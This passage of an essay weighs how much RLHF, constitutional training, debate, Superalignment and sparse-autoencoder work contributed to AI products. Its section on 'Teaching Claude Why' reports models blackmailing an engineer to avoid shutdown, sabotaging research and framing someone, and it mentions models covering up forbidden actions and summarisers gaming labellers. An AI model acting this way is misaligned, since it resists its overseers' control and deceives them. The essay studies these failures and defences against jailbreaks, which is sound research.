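The InstructGPT paper doesn't support it, though. In one test with prompts likely to draw out offensive text, the imitation model was the least toxic, but its text was also the least coherent and labellers liked it least. InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when users asked for toxic text, since OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training. Later systems used RLHF to teach refusals, so these results don't settle what the method did for ChatGPT.

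### Would someone else have built it?

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, alignment researchers deserve less credit if others would soon have developed it without them. Christiano thought others would have. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he described Schulman as a reinforcement-learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good. Schulman also helped develop PPO, the algorithm used in the last stage of RLHF.

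Oliver was unimpressed, arguing that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had persuaded him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Oliver wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations without ties to Christiano. He knew of none at laboratories focused on capabilities except Anthropic, whose staff were largely former OpenAI employees. He counted a year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the gap was nearly two and a half years from GPT-3's first release in mid-2020, which strengthens his argument.

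Academic research gives Christiano some of the independent evidence that Oliver asked for. In *APRIL*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) of the Technical University of Darmstadt combined preference learning with reinforcement learning to summarise documents. They happened to choose the same acronym as the French group. Their reason for using preferences was practical, since users find it easier to state a preference than to write an example summary. *APRIL* appeared a year before OpenAI's first RLHF paper on language.

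In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues, including the same three researchers, learned a reward function from human ratings of summaries and trained a system to maximise it. Ziegler and colleagues called this work concurrent with their own. They also cited researchers who had used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems.

So other people were clearly close to the method. But these projects all came after the 2017 paper and may owe something to it. They were also small, whereas OpenAI's team had to recruit and train labellers, build software for large models and discover which shortcuts failed. A university group might not have had the money for this. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of labelling, and their larger model needed about 320 days of processor time for reinforcement learning alone. A commercial laboratory could have paid for this once it saw the value.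 Christiano holds that alignment researchers did it "before it was a big deal commercially", and that others would have done it once it became commercially important.

Without speculative alignment research, I think RLHF would probably have been developed later rather than never. I'm much less certain how long the delay would have been, but even a year or two would have mattered a great deal in this market.

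### RLHF's place in later training

Developers have since added other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, uses human comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. It is still closely related to RLHF. With the drift penalty above, the best possible model is one that satisfies

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ ρ(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

Rearranging this gives the reward as β log (π/ρ) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels when comparing two responses. Developers can substitute that expression into the reward model's loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. A company that uses DPO has replaced RLHF's training procedure but kept its objective, so some of the credit should carry over.

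Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has different origins from RLHF. In mathematics and programming, software can often confirm that an answer is correct, so the training doesn't need human preferences. Researchers were already training language systems on automatically computed rewards in 2015. To the extent that today's coding and reasoning products owe their value to this kind of training, RLHF deserves less credit for them than for ChatGPT. Human preferences remain useful for qualities that no program can grade, such as tone or the quality of advice, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of a current model's revenue depends on them.

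### How much credit each account implies

Counterfactual credit is the part of a result that would have come later, or not at all, without the research. For a product, a simple estimate is its yearly value, times the share of that value it would lose without the method, times the number of years until someone else would have developed the method.

Suppose a chatbot earns $10 billion a year. On an account like Christiano's, a version trained by imitation might have earned 90% as much, and another team might have added RLHF within a year. The credit due to RLHF is then $10 billion × 0.1 × 1, or $1 billion. On an account more like Oliver's, the chatbot might have earned half as much without RLHF for three years, which raises the credit to $15 billion. Neither set of assumptions is extreme, yet the answers differ by a factor of 15. Even $1 billion would be an excellent return on a small research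 team.

Only part of that credit would belong to speculative research. Akrour and colleagues supplied the basic approach, Jaques and colleagues the drift penalty, and capabilities researchers the language models and training algorithms. The work from 2020 onwards was increasingly product development. Speculative alignment research contributed the decision to scale up learning from preferences when most researchers thought it impractical, and then to try it on language models before there was a market for the result. It probably brought RLHF forward, perhaps by a year or more, but there is too little evidence for a precise figure.

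People who cite RLHF as proof that alignment research can be commercially valuable need something like Oliver's account, in which the method was commercially decisive and nobody else was about to build it. Oliver considered that a reason to regret the research. Christiano's account makes the research look safer but a much weaker commercial success story. Oliver complained that people in the safety community had argued both that RLHF work made a real difference and that others would have done it anyway. Both can be true if the work made RLHF arrive sooner, but then advocates should claim credit only for the time gained.

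### Did it prepare researchers for harder oversight?

Christiano's original aim was to make it possible to work on harder problems, especially supervising AI whose output people can't easily judge. By that standard RLHF had some success. It gave researchers a working system to build on, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use it as a component. OpenAI had already applied it to summarising whole books, where checking a summary takes a person a very long time.

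RLHF also produced real examples of oversight going wrong. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, so labellers may have rewarded them without considering whether the summary was good. Using the first three sentences of the post as the summary did slightly better than the model. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions to reward humility had caused it. These are minor failures, but they show a model learning what its judges reward instead of what its developers want, which is the problem Christiano expected to become dangerous in stronger systems.

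RLHF did not solve that problem, and its developers did not say it had. Ouyang and colleagues listed it as a disadvantage that their approach did not directly face difficulties that arise only with superhuman AI. The early start may also have gained less than Christiano hoped. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on much smaller models than they did, and most of the follow-up research went poorly on GPT-3. He finds one argument against the work's impact most convincing, which is that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on methods that worked better with small models.

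## What did constitutional training contribute to products?

Christiano hoped that RLHF would lead to methods in which AI helps people supervise other AI. Constitutional training is one such method, and the research behind it was only partly speculative. Anthropic has used some form of the method in Claude since 2023. It made harmlessness training easier to revise, but there is much less evidence that it made money.

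### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
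2. The developers ask it to criticise its answer according to a written principle, which they pick at random from a set of 16. The model might point out that it has helped to invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem.
4. The developers repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have four revisions.
5. They fine-tune a language model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

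The second stage is RLHF with an AI judge. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A "feedback model" then uses a principle to choose between them in a multiple-choice question. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The developers train a preference model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

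An AI judge also gives a measure of its confidence. If the feedback model assigns a probability of 0.45 to option A and 0.15 to option B, the label is 75% for A. Under the preference-model formula used in RLHF, the scores that best fit this label differ by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these graded labels than from treating every choice as certain.

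"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tested letting the feedback model reason in writing before it chose between two responses. The model then put almost all the probability on one response in nearly every comparison, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 40% and 60% helped, because it limited the score difference implied by any label to about 0.4.

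The method replaced only some of the human labels. The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the total. They also wrote the principles and 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

### The comparison with RLHF

To test the result, Bai and colleagues collected about 18,400 comparisons from crowdworkers, who talked to pairs of models and picked the better response at each step. The baseline was an RLHF model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

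The constitutional model was less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. It was also "virtually never evasive". Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and one objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The new model usually engaged with the question and explained its objection.

The comparison was not quite fair to RLHF, though. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked workers only which response was more harmless, which probably rewarded evasion. For the new test, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The RLHF model had learned from labels collected under the old instructions, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the change probably lowered its scores. They did not report results for an RLHF model retrained on labels collected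 under the new instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from using an AI judge.

The same mismatch shows why the method was useful. Once Anthropic decided it disliked evasive answers, its old labels were out of date, and replacing them would have meant hiring people to make many thousands of new judgements. With a constitution, developers can rewrite the principles and have the feedback model label everything again. When overtrained models became preachy and began reassuring people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve.

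Some parts of the method mattered less than its name might suggest. Using more principles did not noticeably improve harmlessness scores, although Bai and colleagues expected it to make responses more varied. Large models did about as well when they revised their answers without criticising them first. The team chose the principles for this first constitution in what it called a "fairly ad hoc" way.

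### From 16 principles to 20,000 words

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, three months after the paper. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the company's earlier constitution drew on the UN's human rights declaration, technology platforms' safety practices and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. It also included principles meant to reflect non-Western views.

Anthropic replaced that approach in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) described the new constitution as an attempt to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and states that it plays "a crucial role in our training process". On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed how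 Anthropic uses the 20,000-word document in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, the two stages of the 2022 method.

Constitutional training is used in a shipped system, Claude. But the method used today differs from the one that Bai and colleagues tested, and it never replaced RLHF. When Anthropic trained Claude 4 in 2025, most of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was still what its researchers call "standard chat-based RLHF data". It would be very difficult to determine how much each method contributed to Claude.

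### Teaching Claude Why

That account of Claude 4's data comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigated a failure. Anthropic had found that models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes behaved terribly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training. The training consisted mostly of conversations, but in the scenarios the model was using software tools and acting on its own.

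The researchers gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training set sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
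| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of an AI resisting temptation did little, even though the temptations were very like the ones in the tests. Adding good reasons to the examples helped far more. In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, so they looked much less like the tests. They still worked as well as the largest dataset, using about 1/28 as much data.

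The advice data also drew on the method Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model drafted each answer, then revised it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this revision, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Having a model revise its work against written principles therefore still made a large difference more than three years later.

A low score might only mean that a model has learned to pass a particular test, so the researchers also ran an automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result.

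Anthropic's products showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from that training than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The two products differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that was a fairly easy test because the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless.

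OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a related approach. OpenAI trained a model on documents that showed AI behaving either well or badly. The effects of the bad documents mostly disappeared after later training in reasoning. On realistic tests of conversation and independent work, models trained on good documents scored about the same as those trained on bad ones. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But its result is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's technique would work elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues themselves caution that other organisations may get different results.

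Doubts also come from inside Anthropic. In the post *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that generalisation was poor or good depending on the training data. Lindsey wrote "often", which allows for the cases that generalised well. Even Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when researchers asked what "Claude" thinks than when they asked what "you" think, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the character in the constitution.

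Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues report that alignment improved. Anthropic changed other parts of its training at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the constitution alone. The researchers say that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they did not test. The work is good evidence that current models have lower measured risk, but weaker evidence about later, stronger ones.

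### Filters built from written rules

Anthropic has also used written rules to build filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, that run alongside Claude and block dangerous material, such as help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the process as similar to Constitutional AI. Developers write rules that allow some content, such as a recipe for mustard, and prohibit other content, such as a recipe for mustard gas. Claude then generates many example requests and answers of both kinds, and the developers train the filters on them.

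The first version blocked most attempts to get around Claude's safeguards but was expensive to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a much cheaper replacement:

| | 2025 version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attempts fell from 86% to 4.4% | People found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
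| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% |

The protection figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to calculate an improvement, but Anthropic reports that the newer system had the lowest rate of successful attempts of any approach it had tested. The drop in wrongful refusals is also less certain than it looks, because the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 test amounted to about 19 conversations out of 5,000 and was not statistically significant.

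The cost reduction is easier to interpret. If a company spent $1 billion a year running the models it protects, the added cost of the classifiers would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a larger, 40-fold reduction because it compares the final system with an intermediate design from the same paper rather than with the 2025 version.

Not all of this is due to constitutional training. The newer system adds little compute largely because it first checks Claude's internal activity, a technique that came from interpretability research, and runs a more powerful filter only on suspicious conversations. It also only reduces overhead that safety measures had created, so it lowers the alignment tax without making it negative.

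The filters could still be worth a great deal to Anthropic. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company may release models with certain dangerous abilities only if it has adequate safeguards. If it could not release such a model without the filters, some of the model's revenue might be attributable to them. But a competitor with looser rules could sell a similar model without filters, so the size of this benefit depends on how strictly Anthropic or its regulators enforce the requirement.

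### Do customers pay for it?

Anthropic's executives think safety helps sales. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In a sales document, Anthropic tells businesses that its commitment to safety gives them a competitive advantage, and mentions the principles it builds into training.

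Companies usually have to be more careful in a share prospectus, where they can be liable for misleading investors. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026, presents safety as part of the company's purpose. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. This legal commitment doesn't show that customers pay more for safer models.

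The prospectus also lists safety as a possible threat to sales. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protections. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

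We can't learn much about constitutional training from Anthropic's legal structure or its dispute with the Pentagon. A company could adopt the same structure and refuse the same military contracts while training its models entirely on human labels. People who say that safety helps or hurts Anthropic's business often mean its reputation or policies, not a research method.

There is little independent evidence about buyers. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people from the first half of 2026, in which the most common ways of judging AI were productivity (55%) and cost (51%). The survey was not specifically about Claude. Inter Capital, an investment firm, ranks coding first among Claude's selling points and reliability for regulated industries second, and attributes the second partly to Anthropic's published safety research, legal structure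 and governance. That is plausible, since a bank may ask about these before signing a contract, but the ranking is the firm's opinion, not a measurement of why customers bought.

No independent study appears to have asked whether constitutional training, or safety in general, decided a customer's choice of Claude.

Anthropic's rapid revenue growth doesn't show what constitutional training contributed to its products. The company has used the method throughout Claude's commercial life, so there is no version of the business without it for comparison. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't isolate the method's effect either, because the companies also differ in their products' coding ability, prices, computing capacity and much else.

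In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by a little under half over the previous quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames models that were weaker than competitors', problems with data retention for the Fable model and possibly the season. Anthropic used constitutional training both before and during the slowdown. If these other factors can reduce growth so much in three months, they could also hide an effect of the training method or be mistaken for one.

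Anthropic could measure the effect directly with an experiment, though this would be expensive. The company could train two versions of the same model, one with AI judgements about harm and one with up-to-date human judgements, then assign customers to them at random and see which group spent more.

Without such an experiment, the easiest benefit to estimate is the saving on labels. At an invented price of $5 each, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in the 2022 paper would have cost about $900,000. That is tiny for a company with billions in revenue, even if Anthropic avoided the expense many times over. Faster revision is probably worth more, because a delay to a major model could cost far more than the labels. But Anthropic could have used human labels instead, so Claude's use of constitutional training doesn't justify crediting the method with a large share of Claude's revenue.

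### Was it speculative research?

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for their work. The first was to study how AI could help people supervise other AI, including systems that match or exceed human ability. They expected this problem to matter more later. The other three were goals that anyone developing an assistant in 2022 could have had: to stop evasive answers, make a model's principles easier to see, and avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changed.

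Constitutional training looks more like applied research with a long-term motive than speculative research. Anthropic was not yet selling Claude when it published the paper, but it was already training AI assistants and had found them too evasive. The method addressed that problem, and a product followed within months. By contrast, Christiano had started on RLHF years before there was a product for it.

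The project's long-term goal of using AI to supervise work that people can't check also remains largely untested. In the 2022 experiments, crowdworkers could judge whether the answers were harmful, so the results show only that AI can replace human judges on a task people can already do. Bai and colleagues said that supervising work beyond human ability to check would require the supervising model to become more capable along with the system it supervises, and to stay aligned.

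The success of constitutional training also wasn't independent of RLHF's. The method starts with an RLHF model and reuses RLHF's preference model and reinforcement learning. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both the constitutional training paper and the 2017 RLHF paper. The earlier calculation for 40 projects assumed that successes were independent. If constitutional training was very likely to work once RLHF had, the two count as little more than one success and are even weaker evidence of a high payoff rate than that calculation suggested.

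## Which company alignment programmes were stopped, redirected or left unused?

AI companies have started many alignment programmes besides RLHF and constitutional training. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have ended, shrunk or redirected several of them. Most of these never became part of a product, although offshoots of a few have helped companies train or test one.

Companies may give up on a programme because the idea fails, because existing models are too weak for it, because leaders, money or computing power go elsewhere, or because another team takes over the work. Only the first is clear evidence against the idea. But all four lower the success rate, since a project that ran out of computing power, for example, has not succeeded.

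The programmes below are known because prominent researchers ran them or someone wrote candidly about what went wrong, so they are not a random sample.

### Debate

Three of the programmes aimed for scalable oversight, which means letting people supervise AI work they can't judge unaided. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed one in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which made the better case. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

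Debate could also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. Someone checking everything would have to examine a million claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the opponent attacks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows one path of six steps.

Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory. A judge who can only check short arguments can verify answers to problems in NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be much larger than NP and includes working out who wins certain complicated games.

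Their experiment was far more modest. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debating programs chose them.

OpenAI then paid people to debate hard questions, including physics problems, and found a serious flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Christiano called it the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can truthfully say that there is a mistake, but can only guess where. A judge who examines one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. The judge can't reject every argument that might hide a mistake, because a dishonest debater could raise the same suspicion about a sound one.

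By early 2021, Irving had moved to DeepMind and Christiano had left OpenAI. In his essay on RLHF, Christiano wrote that debate and methods that break up tasks had made little progress because the models were too weak. He had expected models the size of Curie, a version of GPT-3 that outsiders estimate has about 7 billion parameters, to be enough, and wrote that he was off by a factor of about 100. If he meant parameters, the methods needed a model several times larger than the full GPT-3.

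Debate results did improve with stronger models. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. Language model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. But these judges lacked information, whereas a person supervising superhuman AI may have all the information and still not understand it.

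Work on the obfuscation problem also resumed. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest debater can't win with an argument whose mistake nobody can find. By then Irving worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the British government was paying for part of the research that OpenAI had begun.

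No developer appears to have reported training a shipped model through debate. The method has reached level 1 because it works as published in limited experiments. Persuasive results with language models took about six years, so a company that judged the project after three would have recorded it as a failure.

### Breaking hard tasks into easier ones

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei published a related method, iterated amplification, later in 2018. It is meant to build up a model's ability without anyone having to judge a very hard answer directly:

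1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of a weak model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer by itself.
4. The person and the improved model repeat the process with harder questions.

OpenAI tested this on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in place of the person. The model learned the tasks about as well as one trained directly on correct answers, but somewhat more slowly. This is a level 1 result on toy problems. It doesn't show that people can break up questions on topics such as company strategy without losing something important.

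DeepMind's version was recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and five colleagues set out in a research agenda, also in 2018. It starts from the learned reward model used in RLHF. When a task becomes too hard for people to judge alone, developers use human feedback on easier tasks to train assistants that help people judge the harder one. For a model that writes novels, one assistant might check the plot for contradictions while another checks the prose. The agenda contained no experiment testing the recursive part.

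Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021, and the two companies' ideas more or less merged there. Jeff Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books by summarising short sections, then summarising those summaries. People could give feedback on each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

OpenAI had more success with models that criticise. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested possible criticisms. Two years later OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which looks for mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. People who reviewed code with it did better than people without it 60% of the time, and OpenAI said it had begun building such models into the process that produces its human feedback for RLHF.

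CriticGPT is the closest these three proposals came to a product. OpenAI announced that it intended to use CriticGPT to help people judge answers, but gave no measure of the effect on ChatGPT. If it did use it this way, recursive reward modelling arguably reached level 2 indirectly, by helping to train a shipped model. But someone at OpenAI could easily have thought of an automatic code reviewer without a theory of how to supervise superhuman AI.

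Constitutional training further complicates the count because it is also a form of scalable oversight, and it reached a product. A reader who counts scalable oversight as one large programme could therefore call it a success, but counting debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling and constitutional training separately gives one clear success at level 2 and one doubtful success.

### Superalignment

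OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, in July 2023. They wanted to solve the core technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years, mainly by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Earlier that year, only about seven of the roughly 400 people at OpenAI were on its scalable alignment team.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement in 2023. This could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 20% in total, which would average 5% a year. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of what the company had three years later.

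The team apparently did not get the computing power it was promised, even on a modest reading of the pledge. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. People who have just left after a dispute are not neutral sources, but several people gave Fortune much the same account, and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict it.

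#### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team's best-known research was on how people could supervise a model smarter than they are, a problem nobody could study directly in 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, in place of the people. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those imperfect labels. They hoped GPT-4 would learn the intended task from the labels and outperform the small model.

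They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model trained by weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the strong model trained on weak labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, or 75% of the gap.

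Simple training recovered about 25% of the gap on the standard language tasks where the models differed most. Training GPT-4 to favour its own confident answers over conflicting labels raised this to nearly 80%. But simple training recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, the task closest to OpenAI's business.

Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copies the errors of a GPT-2-level model. In that case, their results would be too optimistic about superhuman AI. The method passes level 1 on some tasks but did not become part of any known OpenAI product.

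#### Where the people and projects went

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team about ten months after announcing it, moving the remaining members to other research groups. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike went to Anthropic, where he planned to continue working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research.

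Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which the company asked Claude to find better ways of using weak models to teach stronger ones. The problem came from OpenAI's 2023 paper, and giving it to an AI was close to the Superalignment plan.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that were tested on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents read the literature, propose a training method and try it on a model for about half an hour. Their best methods reduced the failures without much loss of general ability, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each spent up to eight hours on the same benchmarks, did worse. Giving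 the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both this study and OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, so he has worked on both parts of the plan. The new result would have been good news for Superalignment, but it leaves the team's central problem unsolved. Public benchmarks could score these failures, which Chen and colleagues contrast with tasks that people find hard to supervise, including scalable oversight itself, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed.

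OpenAI has reorganised several times since 2024, breaking up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Neither closure belongs in a count of stopped alignment research projects, because AGI Readiness advised on preparing for very capable AI and Mission Alignment, despite its name, mostly helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI still has alignment researchers, whose projects include the study of alignment midtraining described in the previous section.

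### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The clearest case of a company changing course because of disappointing results is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Individual numbers often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network overlaps concepts so that it can store more of them than it has neurons.

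Sparse autoencoders were meant to undo the overlap. Given an activation *x*, the autoencoder computes its list of features *f*, then uses *f* to produce a copy, *x̂*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps most features off. Ideally, one feature might then stand for "legal language" and another for "the user is upset".

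Anthropic showed in October 2023 that sparse autoencoders worked on a very small model, and other companies soon began working on them too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the method. It released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

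#### The harmful-intent experiment

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether autoencoders helped detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised a request with a "jailbreak", a piece of text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The simplest alternative was a linear probe, which doesn't need an autoencoder. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

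The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. To do well, a detector would have to recognise intent instead of memorising suspicious words.

Smith and colleagues expected the sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to latch on to accidental patterns in its training data. They found the opposite:

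| Detector | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | Perfect | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit them well | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted them well | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The 0.999 is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Further training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

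Another test suggested that one cause was the autoencoder losing information that mattered for the task. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of each activation instead of the original. This probe did almost as well as the original probe on the training prompts, but its score on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower. It would therefore rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the original probe.

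The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the linear probe benefited from data they had helped to clean. The researchers found an autoencoder feature that responded to question marks, and from it they learned that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison. They thought they could probably have found the flaws in other ways, given more time.

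#### Was the idea wrong?

One failed task is weak evidence about a general-purpose tool, and Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans. It mattered more because other groups had also reported failures in making models forget dangerous knowledge and in steering their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder probes with simpler methods on many datasets and also found that the simpler methods generally performed better. It showed that even flaws in datasets could be found without an autoencoder.

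The cause of the failure is less clear. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. Or the concept may be there but current autoencoders learn it badly, which better training might fix. The DeepMind researchers suspected a mixture of the two and found it extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

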